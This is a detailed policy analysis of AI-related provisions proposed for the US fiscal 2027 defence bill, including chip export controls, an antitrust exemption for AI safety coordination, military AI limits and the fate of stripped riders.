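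AI OVERWATCH covers direct sales and has separate rules for two groups of chips. It would temporarily ban exports of the most advanced ones, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, to China and other "countries of concern". The ban would last at least two years in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version, according to The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia’s China win* (2026). The Senate version cut that to 18 months. If Congress enacted the Senate version at the end of December 2026, the ban would expire in mid-2028, before Trump leaves office.

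For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department could still approve exports, but it could not give blanket approval. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the department would first have to certify three things to Congress:

- The exports would not reduce American supply or use up factory capacity needed for it.
- They would not break existing rules about who may use the chips and for what.
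- They would not help unauthorised parties use the chips remotely.

The first of these keeps part of the GAIN AI Act's purpose but replaces a duty on chipmakers with a judgment by the department. The department could probably make that judgment generously if it wanted the sales to go ahead. But if it did nothing, the chips would stay in the United States, whereas Trump could weaken the TikTok ban by not enforcing it.

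Some supporters wanted Congress to have more power than this. A coalition letter announced by FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish foreign policy think tank, asked Congress to review chip exports as it reviews foreign arms sales. Congress gets advance notice of arms sales and can pass a resolution to stop one, but the president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never blocked a sale this way. Banks's summary of the Senate text lists the certification but no such review, which suggests that the sponsors may have softened the bill to get it into the package.

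Banks presented AI OVERWATCH as writing Trump's own restrictions into law. The Star described the House bill as a response to Trump's decision to loosen them. Both descriptions are partly right. The ban on Blackwell sales matches the administration's policy at the time, but a statute would prevent a president from reversing that policy on his own. Trump had changed his mind about the H20 within months. Even if the White House has no plan to sell Blackwells to China, it may want to keep the option of offering them in a trade negotiation.

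The MATCH Act is meant to push allied governments to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. American controls alone do not cut off China's supply, because it can buy some of these machines from companies in the Netherlands and Japan. Congress cannot order other countries to restrict sales, but it can put pressure on those that refuse, for example by extending American controls to foreign machines that contain American technology. An ally that resents the pressure may cooperate less on other things.

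The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips abroad, to prevent chips licensed for one country from being smuggled into another. Nvidia has objected to proposals for building controls into its chips, arguing that they could create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. That objection is stronger against a remote off-switch than against a location check, so its strength would depend on what the final text required companies to install.

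### Who wanted the chip bills, and who wanted a "clean" NDAA

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three bills, including AI OVERWATCH by 42 votes to 2. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who rarely agrees with Banks, worked with him to get the bills into the NDAA. Three conservative groups also lobbied the House Speaker and majority leader to keep them in. In a letter published by American Compass and first reported by Semafor, the groups called it "dangerous and shortsighted" to let adversaries buy the chips and tools they need.

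Committee clearance was probably a smaller obstacle for the chip bills than it had been for the ban on state AI laws. House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking are the committees mainly responsible for export controls. Brian Mast, who chairs House Foreign Affairs, submitted his own chip licensing amendment to the House's NDAA, and the House Rules Committee posted it. Warren is the senior Democrat on Senate Banking.

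A news item reprinted by Banks reported significant opposition from the technology industry to all three bills. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to get the provisions removed or weakened, and that Warren had warned against letting corporate profits override national security. The administration had not taken a public position by mid-July, but Semafor later listed the White House among the bills' opponents.

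In November Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued for leaving such clauses out. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wrote that a clean bill would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. (House leaders were asking for something else when they called for a clean stopgap in December. They wanted to separate government funding from the NDAA, and the NDAA could still have carried the chip clauses.)

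The procedural argument for a clean NDAA is that a bill that authorises soldiers' pay should not wait while Congress argues about trade with China. This is less convincing because export controls are not new to the NDAA. The main export control law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, passed as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2019, and Mast's amendment would have added a section to that Act. Chips that can train military AI are also closer to the subject of a defence bill than state rules on hiring software are.

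The other objection is that the controls would do more harm than good. Sales to China help pay for American chipmakers' research, and a ban gives Chinese competitors a home market without their strongest rival. Technical limits written into a statute also go out of date quickly. The 18-month expiry partly addresses this last problem. The strength of the other two points depends on how soon Chinese companies could make comparable chips in large numbers, which the MATCH Act is meant to delay. A clean NDAA would not be neutral, because it would leave the decision about H200 sales with the administration, which had already decided to allow them.

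By one measure, the chip bills were in a weaker position than the GAIN AI Act had been a year earlier. The Senate had passed that act as part of its NDAA, whereas AI OVERWATCH was in a package of amendments to a bill that the Senate had refused to debate. Banks's word "secured" refers to an agreement among the bill's managers, which the final negotiators could ignore.

But the timing helped the chip bills. If negotiators put them in the NDAA in December, Trump would have to sign or veto it within weeks of the end of the Congress. After a veto, members would have little time for anything except an override, as in 2020. The White House had a much better chance of stopping the clauses before the text was final, as it had done in 2025.

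### An antitrust exemption for AI safety

The FDD Action letter also warned about distillation, in which a developer copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers. American AI companies might defend themselves better if they shared information about suspicious customers, and they might also want to agree on precautions against dangers in their own models. Either step carries legal risk, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and lets people harmed by an illegal agreement sue for three times their losses.

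Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Banks proposed an exemption on 13 July in amendment SA 6561 to the Senate's NDAA. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026) prints it among that day's amendments. It covers the potential for AI to do any of six things, which in shortened form are:

- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
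- disrupt critical infrastructure or take it out of its operators' control, with serious effects
- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down the AI
- improve AI systems' abilities autonomously in a way that risks one of the first three results
- be stolen, developed or used by China or another listed country in a way that threatens national security
- be open to unauthorised access that could cause such harms or benefit such a country.

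The exemption would let companies exchange information or help each other to deal with these risks. It would also let them coordinate on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development, training or release of AI, provided that they first sent the Attorney General a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need approval.

Suppose two developers each find that their next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Each would wait six months for better safeguards if the other did too, but neither wants to lose customers by waiting alone. An agreement to wait might violate antitrust law because it would limit what both companies sell. Under SA 6561, they could make the agreement after notifying the Attorney General. If a customer sued, they would have to show that they had probably acted in good faith and only to reduce the risk.

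That burden of proof limits the protection the exemption gives. The companies could still be sued, and a judge might have to decide whether a delay that also gave them time to fix a commercial problem was really about safety. The amendment allows an "insubstantial part" of what they exchange to serve another purpose, but a cautious company might still decide not to rely on the exemption.

Critics of such exemptions could reasonably worry about abuse. The amendment's information-sharing part explicitly does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. That limit does not cover coordinated delays, presumably because an agreement to hold back a product is hard to distinguish from a limit on supply. The amendment also exempts what companies submit to the Attorney General from disclosure, so the public might not learn that an agreement existed.

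Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill, S. 5105, on 23 July. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) promotes the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. It mentions loss of control over advanced AI but not coordinated delays, which were probably the most important part of the amendment for frontier safety. It includes endorsements from Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which seldom support the same AI law. Gail Slater of American Compass, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, accepted that information sharing between rivals can harm competition but thought the bill kept that risk small.

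The exemption has wide support partly because it would not require anyone to do anything. A developer could refuse every proposal for a delay and be unaffected by the law. The chip bills, by contrast, would cost particular companies a great deal of money.

In late July the separate bill had one co-sponsor and had seen no action since its introduction, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The NDAA gave the exemption a better chance of passing. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured the exemption in the defence bill earlier that year. They can only have secured the managers' agreement, because the Senate had not adopted any amendment to S. 4784. SA 6561 was still "on the table", the Senate's phrase for an amendment that is available but has not come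 up.

Negotiators could include the clause in the final NDAA anyway. They would normally ask the House and Senate Judiciary Committees first, since those committees handle antitrust law. On the morning of 7 December, senators had not released the final text, and there was no public decision on whether it would include the exemption.

### Limits on the Pentagon's own AI

Clauses on military AI face fewer procedural obstacles because they are not really riders. They fall within the Armed Services Committees' jurisdiction, so they need no waiver letter from another chair and would survive an objection that they were off the subject. The Senate committee approved a set of these clauses in June, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports.

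Congress can put such limits in law or leave them to the Pentagon. The department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department can rewrite that directive itself, but a rule in the NDAA would last until Congress repealed it. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged negotiators to include robust limits covering safety, ethics and the military's legal obligations. Field (2026) observed in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that lawmakers and the Pentagon had by then spent a year disagreeing in public.

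The House and Senate texts had different standing in the talks. The full House had passed its bill, including the military AI provisions, while the Senate's AI rules had the support of 18 committee members and had never reached the floor. Senators who wanted the stricter version of any rule therefore could not cite a vote by the full Senate for it.

Enforcement may matter as much as the wording. The Pentagon broke the notice rule on Guantánamo transfers. Limits on military AI would be harder to check, because the systems are often classified and few people outside the department would know of a violation. A matching limitation rider in the defence spending bill could strengthen the limits somewhat, but Congress would have to renew it every year.

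### What was still undecided

Rosenberg's partial list of additions to the year-end package, given on 7 December, did not include the ban on state AI laws. House members had introduced the latest version of the ban, the three-year preemption proposal from June, as a separate draft. The antitrust exemption was the clause that dealt most directly with frontier AI safety, and it would permit precautions but not require them.

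Congress still had to decide whether to pass the NDAA together with the stopgap spending bill, whether to include the chip bills and the antitrust exemption in the NDAA, and how much to spend on defence for the full year.

| Clause | Chamber | Latest status, 7 December 2026 | Next obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Both | House Foreign Affairs approved it 42–2; planned for the Senate manager's amendment in July, but no Senate vote | White House opposition; the final NDAA text |
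| MATCH Act and Chip Security Act | Both | House Foreign Affairs approved versions; planned for the same Senate amendment | The same |
| Schiff–Banks antitrust exemption | Senate | Reportedly secured in the NDAA, but no vote; S. 5105 introduced separately | Clearance by the Judiciary Committees; the final NDAA text |
| Senate rules on military AI and autonomous weapons | Senate | Approved in committee in June | Agreement with House negotiators |
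| Any new AI limit in the defence spending bill | Senate | Committee draft dated 15 November | A full-year budget deal, probably in the next Congress |
| Ban on state AI laws | House | Separate draft from June | Finding a vehicle, then 60 votes in the Senate |

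## What happens to a provision after it is stripped?

Negotiators could still drop any of the AI clauses from the fiscal 2027 defence bill. A dropped clause has no legal force, but its sponsors can try to enact it another way. Their success seems to depend on why the clause was removed and whether the people who blocked it can still do so.

### The stopgap of December 2024

On 17 December 2024 congressional leaders published a continuing resolution to keep agencies open until March. Axios' *Congress slips AI China competition bills into CR* (2024) highlighted two of its riders. One restricted American investment in Chinese technology, including AI. The other was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires websites to remove sexual images, including deepfakes, posted without the consent of the person shown.

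Elon Musk, then an adviser to President-elect Trump, spent the next day campaigning against the stopgap. He called it "one of the worst bills ever written", according to Axios' *Tech measures in limbo after CR collapse* (2024). Trump came out against it too, and House leaders withdrew it. The House voted down a second version. A third passed the House 366 to 34 and the Senate 85 to 11, according to Brownstein's *Shutdown Averted* (2024). The bill had shrunk from more than 1,500 pages to about 100, as Ma (2024) reported in *The spending bill that averted a shutdown shrank*.

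The Washington Times (2024) reported that Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, accused Musk of getting the investment limits dropped "to protect his wallet". But Musk's best-known complaints were about the bill as a whole, and leaders cut nearly everything they did not need to keep agencies open. A rider can be removed in such a broad cut even if hardly anyone objects to it.

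Bloomberg Government's *What to Know in Washington* listed four of the provisions that leaders cut. Those four and the TAKE IT DOWN Act have since fared quite differently from one another.

| Provision cut in December 2024 | What followed | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of the RFK Stadium site to Washington, D.C. | The Senate passed a separate House bill the same night | 6 January 2025 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | A separate law | 19 May 2025 |
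| Limits on investment in Chinese technology | A rider on the fiscal 2026 NDAA | 18 December 2025 |
| Rules for pharmacy benefit managers, which run drug coverage for insurers | Similar rules in a spending law | 3 February 2026 |
| A pay rise for members of Congress | Nothing | Never |

Other sponsors should not expect a success rate of four out of five, because these were prominent provisions with determined backers. Most of the 1,400 lost pages got no press coverage. The other cases below are also unrepresentative, since they include only provisions whose later history could be traced.

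No published study seems to track what happens to provisions after they are stripped. Reynolds and Hanson traced enacted provisions back to earlier bills. Their results show that successful riders have usually failed before, but not how many failed riders eventually succeed. A researcher could start with every clause that one chamber put in its NDAA and negotiators dropped, then search later laws for matching text. The software that Casas Salleras and colleagues used to find hitchhiking bills could probably do most of the matching.

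### The limits on investment in China

Congress considered some investment limits in 2018, long before the stopgap, in a foreign investment law that passed inside the NDAA. After pressure from business, it weakened or removed them and strengthened export controls instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*, updated in March 2026.

In 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add an amendment by John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, to its version of the NDAA. The amendment would have required companies to notify the Treasury of certain investments in China and a few other countries. Patrick McHenry, who chaired House Financial Services, preferred sanctions on individual Chinese companies, and the final bill omitted the amendment, Roll Call reported. A year later, House Republicans were still divided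 between sanctioning particular companies and restricting whole sectors, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Continues to Seek Outbound Investment Deal* (2024).

By December 2024 the Speaker and the Senate majority leader both supported including a version in the next NDAA. This time Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, kept it out, according to Semafor's *US Congress drops China investment curbs from defense bill* (2024). "One person is standing in the way," Cornyn (2024) complained in *China*, a speech on the Senate floor. Jeffries returned to the talks, and a week later the measure went into the stopgap, which then collapsed. Negotiators had already softened the measure by letting the president decide whether to impose sanctions, which earlier drafts had made mandatory, and by removing new powers for the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to EY (2024).

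By the end of 2025, McHenry had retired, and Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican who had sided with him in the House dispute, was sponsoring a bill that matched the Senate's text. That text gave each camp something by restricting whole sectors and also letting the Treasury sanction particular Chinese companies. The idea had also been tried by then, because the Treasury had been running a similar programme since January 2025 under an order Joe Biden issued in August 2023.

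Even so, days before negotiators published the final NDAA, Barr said the measure was still "in flux", partly because the long shutdown had prevented a committee markup, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Congress Could Hand Beijing A Win As China Investment Crackdown Falters*. The negotiators kept the measure but left the ban on state AI laws out of the same bill. Cornyn said the result had taken "nearly five years of work" (Sen. John Cornyn's office, *Ahead of House Passage, Cornyn Praises Long-Awaited Outbound Investment Measures*, 2025).

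The clause was stricter when it returned. The 2023 amendment would have required companies only to report investments, whereas the 2025 law also requires the Treasury to prohibit some of them. The law covers AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries concerned. It expires after seven years.

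Congress left much of the detail to the Treasury, which has 450 days to write the rules, according to White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes to the US Outbound*. That gives it until March 2027. The current rules cover only certain AI systems. The Treasury's October 2026 proposal would ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The ban would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exempt many purely financial ones, such as share purchases, as Wiseman and Tang (2026) explain in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*.

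Companies and investors sent the programme only roughly 100 notifications in about 21 months, according to the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The public comment period on the new rules closes on 7 December 2026, more than three years after the Senate's 91 to 6 vote.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request. The Senate passed it without objection on 3 December 2024. The House had not acted, and the stopgap was the last realistic chance to pass it before the Congress ended.

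After the stopgap collapsed, the bill expired at the end of that Congress. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January 2025, and the Senate passed it again in February, also without objection. Melania Trump campaigned for it at the Capitol in March. The House passed it 409 to 2 on 28 April, and Donald Trump signed it on 19 May. Platforms then had a year to set up their removal systems.

The bill had changed little. Its sponsors had needed the stopgap because they were short of time, but they had plenty at the start of a new Congress. Civil liberties groups warned that the short deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful material, but the House accepted the Senate's text unchanged.

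A large Senate majority is not enough to get a provision enacted this way. The investment limits won 91 votes in the Senate, as did the Kids Online Safety Act, which passed there by 91 to 3 in July 2024. House leaders never brought the Kids Online Safety Act to a vote, and it did not get into the stopgap. That Congress ended without enacting the bill, despite Musk's support.

### Permitting reform

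A stripped provision can also return in parts. In the summer of 2022 Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, agreed to vote for his party's climate and tax bill, and Democratic leaders promised to pass another bill speeding up permits for energy projects. According to Infrastructure Report Card's *Lame-Duck Look Ahead* (2022), the agreement covered a two-year limit on environmental reviews, limits on lawsuits, stronger federal powers over electricity transmission lines, and approval of a gas pipeline in Manchin's state.

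Manchin withdrew his permitting bill from a stopgap spending bill that September because it lacked 60 votes (Rep. Huffman's office, *Senate GOP, liberal Dems find common cause*, 2022). Opponents disliked its contents and objected that it had skipped committee hearings and markup (Roll Call, *Manchin's permit overhaul falls short again*, 2022). In December negotiators left it out of the NDAA. Manchin then forced a vote on adding it as an amendment, which failed 47 to 47 because it needed 60 votes (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, *Manchin Statement on Permitting Reform Vote*, 2022).

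Six months later, Congress addressed many of the same subjects in the law that suspended the debt limit. Republicans had won the House, and Biden needed their votes to avoid a default. The new rules on environmental reviews came from a House Republican bill, the BUILDER Act, according to Akin Gump's *A Look at the Permitting Provisions in the Fiscal Responsibility Act*. They set deadlines of one or two years, depending on the type of review. The law also approved the pipeline Manchin wanted and shielded its permits from court challenges. But it included no general limit on lawsuits, and it replaced the transmission powers with a study.

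A legal commentary co-written by Spies judged that the review rules would have limited practical effect because most of them repeated existing regulations, though a later administration would find them harder to undo. Manchin tried again in 2024 with John Barrasso, a Republican senator from Wyoming, but they could not get the bill into a year-end package. Manchin left the Senate in January 2025.

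### When a mandate becomes a study

The transmission study is typical of what survives when a provision is stripped. Congress told the organisation that oversees the reliability of the power grid to work out how much electricity regions could exchange, and the organisation delivered its findings in November 2024. The study did not require anyone to build a power line. Opponents of a mandate can usually accept a study because they give up little, while the sponsor gets official evidence to use next time.

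The investment limits also went through this stage. In 2022 the House passed a screening programme for investments abroad as part of a large bill on competition with China, but negotiators left it out of the final law. That December's spending law directed the Commerce and Treasury Departments to report on what such a programme would require, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). They reported in March 2023, and Biden's order followed in August. The administration was already considering a programme, so the report may not have caused the order, but preparing it required the two departments to estimate the staff and money they would need.

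NDAA negotiators often replace a stripped provision with something even weaker, a request that the Pentagon brief the committees on the subject. These requests appear in the negotiators' joint explanatory statement, after some of the entries in its list of provisions not adopted. A clause requiring the Pentagon to test every AI model before buying it could become a request for a briefing on how it tests them now. Like the directions that accompany spending bills, these requests are not law, but the Pentagon has good reason to comply.

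### The executive order on state AI laws

The White House had prepared an executive order as a fallback before Congress refused the ban on state AI laws for the second time. A draft circulated in November 2025, while Trump was still asking for the ban in the NDAA. Negotiators published the bill without the ban on 7 December, and Trump announced a "ONE RULE" order the next morning, according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* (2025). He signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December.

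The order required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force that would work only on suits against state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also required the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, and to deny states with such laws their non-deployment funds from BEAD, the broadband programme that Cruz had used for his version of the ban. These funds, the money left after a state has paid for its networks, total roughly $21 billion across the country. On paper, the order threatened far more money than Cruz's clause, which in its final form put only $500 million at stake.

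But an executive order cannot override state law the way a statute can. It is an instruction to federal officials, and it can displace state law only if Congress or the Constitution has given the president that power. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that George W. Bush could not make Texas courts obey an international court's judgment by sending a memorandum. No statute gives the president a general power over state AI laws.

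Under the House's ban, a company that had broken a state AI law could have asked a judge to dismiss the state's case because federal law forbade enforcement. The order gives it no such defence. The task force has to sue over one state law at a time and show that each violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. It could argue that a state is regulating other states' commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs.

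The funding threat has a similar weakness. Congress sets the conditions for states to receive federal money, and an agency can add only those that the statute permits. The law that created BEAD does not mention AI regulation, and the order limits the department to what federal law allows.

### What agencies and courts have done since

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the only state law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The act required companies to guard against discrimination when using AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. The department's intervention appears to have been the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in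 Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

The department alleged that Colorado's act violated the Equal Protection Clause by compelling and authorising discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). It therefore did not need to argue that the order overrode the act. The department could make this allegation because the act exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity. The equal protection argument would be of little use against California's frontier AI law, which deals with catastrophic risks.

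No court ruled on Colorado's AI act. Colorado agreed not to enforce it against xAI while a request to block it was pending, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement, based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. The administration therefore got much of what it wanted without winning the case. But Polis had doubts about the act from the time he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it once, so Colorado might have weakened it anyway.

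On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already repealed that law (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). A policy statement also carries less weight than a regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, in the preface to a rule, that its decisions overrode state law.

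Six months after the order, Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that other states were regulating AI more, through narrower laws on subjects such as children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI and catastrophic risks. Governors had blocked some of the broader bills as too hard on the industry, so the order does not fully explain why the laws were narrower.

Companies can bring their own cases without the order. In July 2026, xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images on First Amendment grounds. A judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The company appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

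Preemption has also returned to Congress in a House draft of June 2026. The draft would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years but, unlike the bans of 2025, would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

### Provisions that do not come back

It is hard to say when a provision has failed for good. The investment limits were left out of two NDAAs and a stopgap, and in early 2025 their supporters expected them to be left out of the next stopgap too, according to NOTUS's *Republican China Hawks Say the Next Government Funding Bill Won't Have China*. The limits became law nine months later. Manchin's limits on lawsuits failed with his 2022 bill, and he left the Senate without getting them. The members' pay rise has not returned either, probably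 because no one wants to sponsor it by name.

A stripped provision is more likely to fail once a Congress ends, because its sponsors must reintroduce it and win over the committees again. Anything negotiators leave out of the fiscal 2027 NDAA will probably have to be reintroduced in January, when Democrats take over both chambers. Jim Banks, who sponsored the chip export bill and the antitrust exemption, will then be in the minority. Those clauses still have a better chance than a purely Republican proposal would, because his Democratic partners, Elizabeth Warren and Adam Schiff, will be in the majority.

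### What courts infer from a deleted clause

Courts sometimes use a deletion to interpret the law that Congress passed. In December 2005 Congress used the annual defence bills to stop Guantánamo detainees from challenging their detention in ordinary federal courts. The final text did not make clear whether this applied to cases already under way, including Salim Hamdan's. An earlier Senate draft would have covered those cases, but senators removed that wording.

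In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court let Hamdan's case continue. It relied mainly on the final text, which expressly covered pending cases in two neighbouring provisions but not in the one at issue. Justice Stevens added that the rejection of the earlier wording "weighs heavily against the Government's interpretation". Justice Scalia dissented and objected to any use of drafting history. Congress passed a new law that October to cover pending cases.

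Courts infer much less from a separate proposal that fails after the law in question has passed. The Supreme Court observed in 2001 that a bill can be proposed for any number of reasons and rejected for just as many. A clause that was removed under the Byrd rule, or cut along with 1,400 other pages, is especially poor evidence of what Congress thought about its merits.

The 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 therefore does not protect state AI laws. They remain in force because no federal statute displaces them, and a court could still strike one down under the Constitution. The vote might matter more in a dispute over the executive order. When the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills, the majority noted that Congress had rejected an amendment in 1947 that would have allowed such seizures.

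If the Commerce Department withheld broadband money from a state because of its AI laws, the state could point out that the Senate had deleted a similar condition. The department could reply that Cruz's clause covered different money, and that a vote in 2025 cannot settle the meaning of a law passed in 2021. A judge would probably first ask whether the 2021 law lets the department impose the condition, and treat the deleted clause as supporting evidence at most.

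## Could a binding frontier AI safety law pass as a rider?

Congress has put AI provisions into defence bills since 2018, but none requires a private company to test a frontier model, report an accident with it or hold back its release. A binding safety law would require at least one of these and penalise developers that refused.

### AI laws already enacted in defence bills

The NDAA for fiscal 2019 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. It published a final report of more than 700 pages in March 2021 and then closed. Its recommendations were not binding, but Congress put some of the early ones into later defence bills.

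The fiscal 2021 act, which Congress passed over Trump's veto, included the National AI Initiative Act. That law set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and authorised money for research institutes. It also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023.

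The Advancing American AI Act, part of the fiscal 2023 act, required federal agencies to list the ways they use AI and the White House budget office to issue guidance on buying and using it. The fiscal 2026 act required the Pentagon to form an AI Futures Steering Committee to study systems more advanced than any that now exist and propose how the armed forces should adopt and control them. The committee's report is due at the end of January 2027.

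Congress has not managed to do the same for the government body that tests frontier models. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in late 2023 without a statute, so a later administration could close it without asking Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to give the institute a legal basis in July 2024, and the House Science Committee approved a similar one, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that September. In October, more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asked Congress to pass such a law by the end of the year.

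Neither bill would have required developers to submit models for testing. Negotiators still left the institute out of the fiscal 2025 NDAA, and that December's stopgap did not include it either. Republicans had little reason to make the institute permanent. They were weeks away from taking over the White House and the Senate, and their platform had promised to repeal the Biden AI order that the institute helped carry out. In June 2025 the Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models by agreement with developers.

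### Do duties on private companies fail?

Congress has passed commissions, research and rules for the government's own AI in defence bills, but not duties on AI developers. This is weak evidence that such duties can't pass, because hardly anyone in Congress had proposed any before 2023. Most attempts since then have been separate bills that never reached the closed talks.

Outside AI safety, Congress has used must-pass bills several times to impose duties on private companies. Examples include the limits on investment in Chinese technology and the Corporate Transparency Act, which was part of the fiscal 2021 NDAA. The act required tens of millions of companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. Members had been introducing versions of it for more than a decade, and the House had passed one in 2019. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, which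 were nearly all the companies the act was meant to cover.

The closest precedent for AI incident reporting is a cybersecurity law. In December 2021 negotiators dropped a clause from the NDAA that would have made operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyberattacks. Congress enacted the requirement three months later in an omnibus spending law. The law will require operators to report an attack within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, but only once the responsible agency has issued detailed rules. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing them.

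The same omnibus even required some e-cigarette makers to get permission before selling their products. These companies had been escaping regulation by using synthetic nicotine instead of nicotine from tobacco. Congress gave them 60 days to apply to the Food and Drug Administration, and another 60 before unauthorised products became illegal. The agency already ran an approval system for other e-cigarettes, so Congress only had to close a gap in it. No agency runs a comparable system for AI models, so a rider requiring approval for them would have to create one.

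Must-pass bills can therefore impose duties on private parties when the relevant committees have already agreed on those duties, and it helps if a regulator already exists. In 2026, the committees had not agreed on duties for frontier AI safety, and it had no existing regulator.

### The Obernolte–Trahan proposals

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the House proposal with three years of preemption, as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1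 billion in property damage.

The plan would have to cover how the developer would secure unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), respond to serious incidents, and address risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

The preemption clause is narrower than the bans of 2025. It covers state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on how people use or deploy one. According to a document from Trahan's office, it would displace a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. The document also says the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

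The line between development and use may be hard to draw. A state law forbidding chatbots to encourage self-harm regulates use, but a developer may have to retrain its model to comply. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the current floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times.

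On 23 July Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among five original co-sponsors. It is a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require model cards (public descriptions of a model), risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors say it would set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. In September, Roll Call still described the Obernolte–Trahan measure as including three years of preemption.

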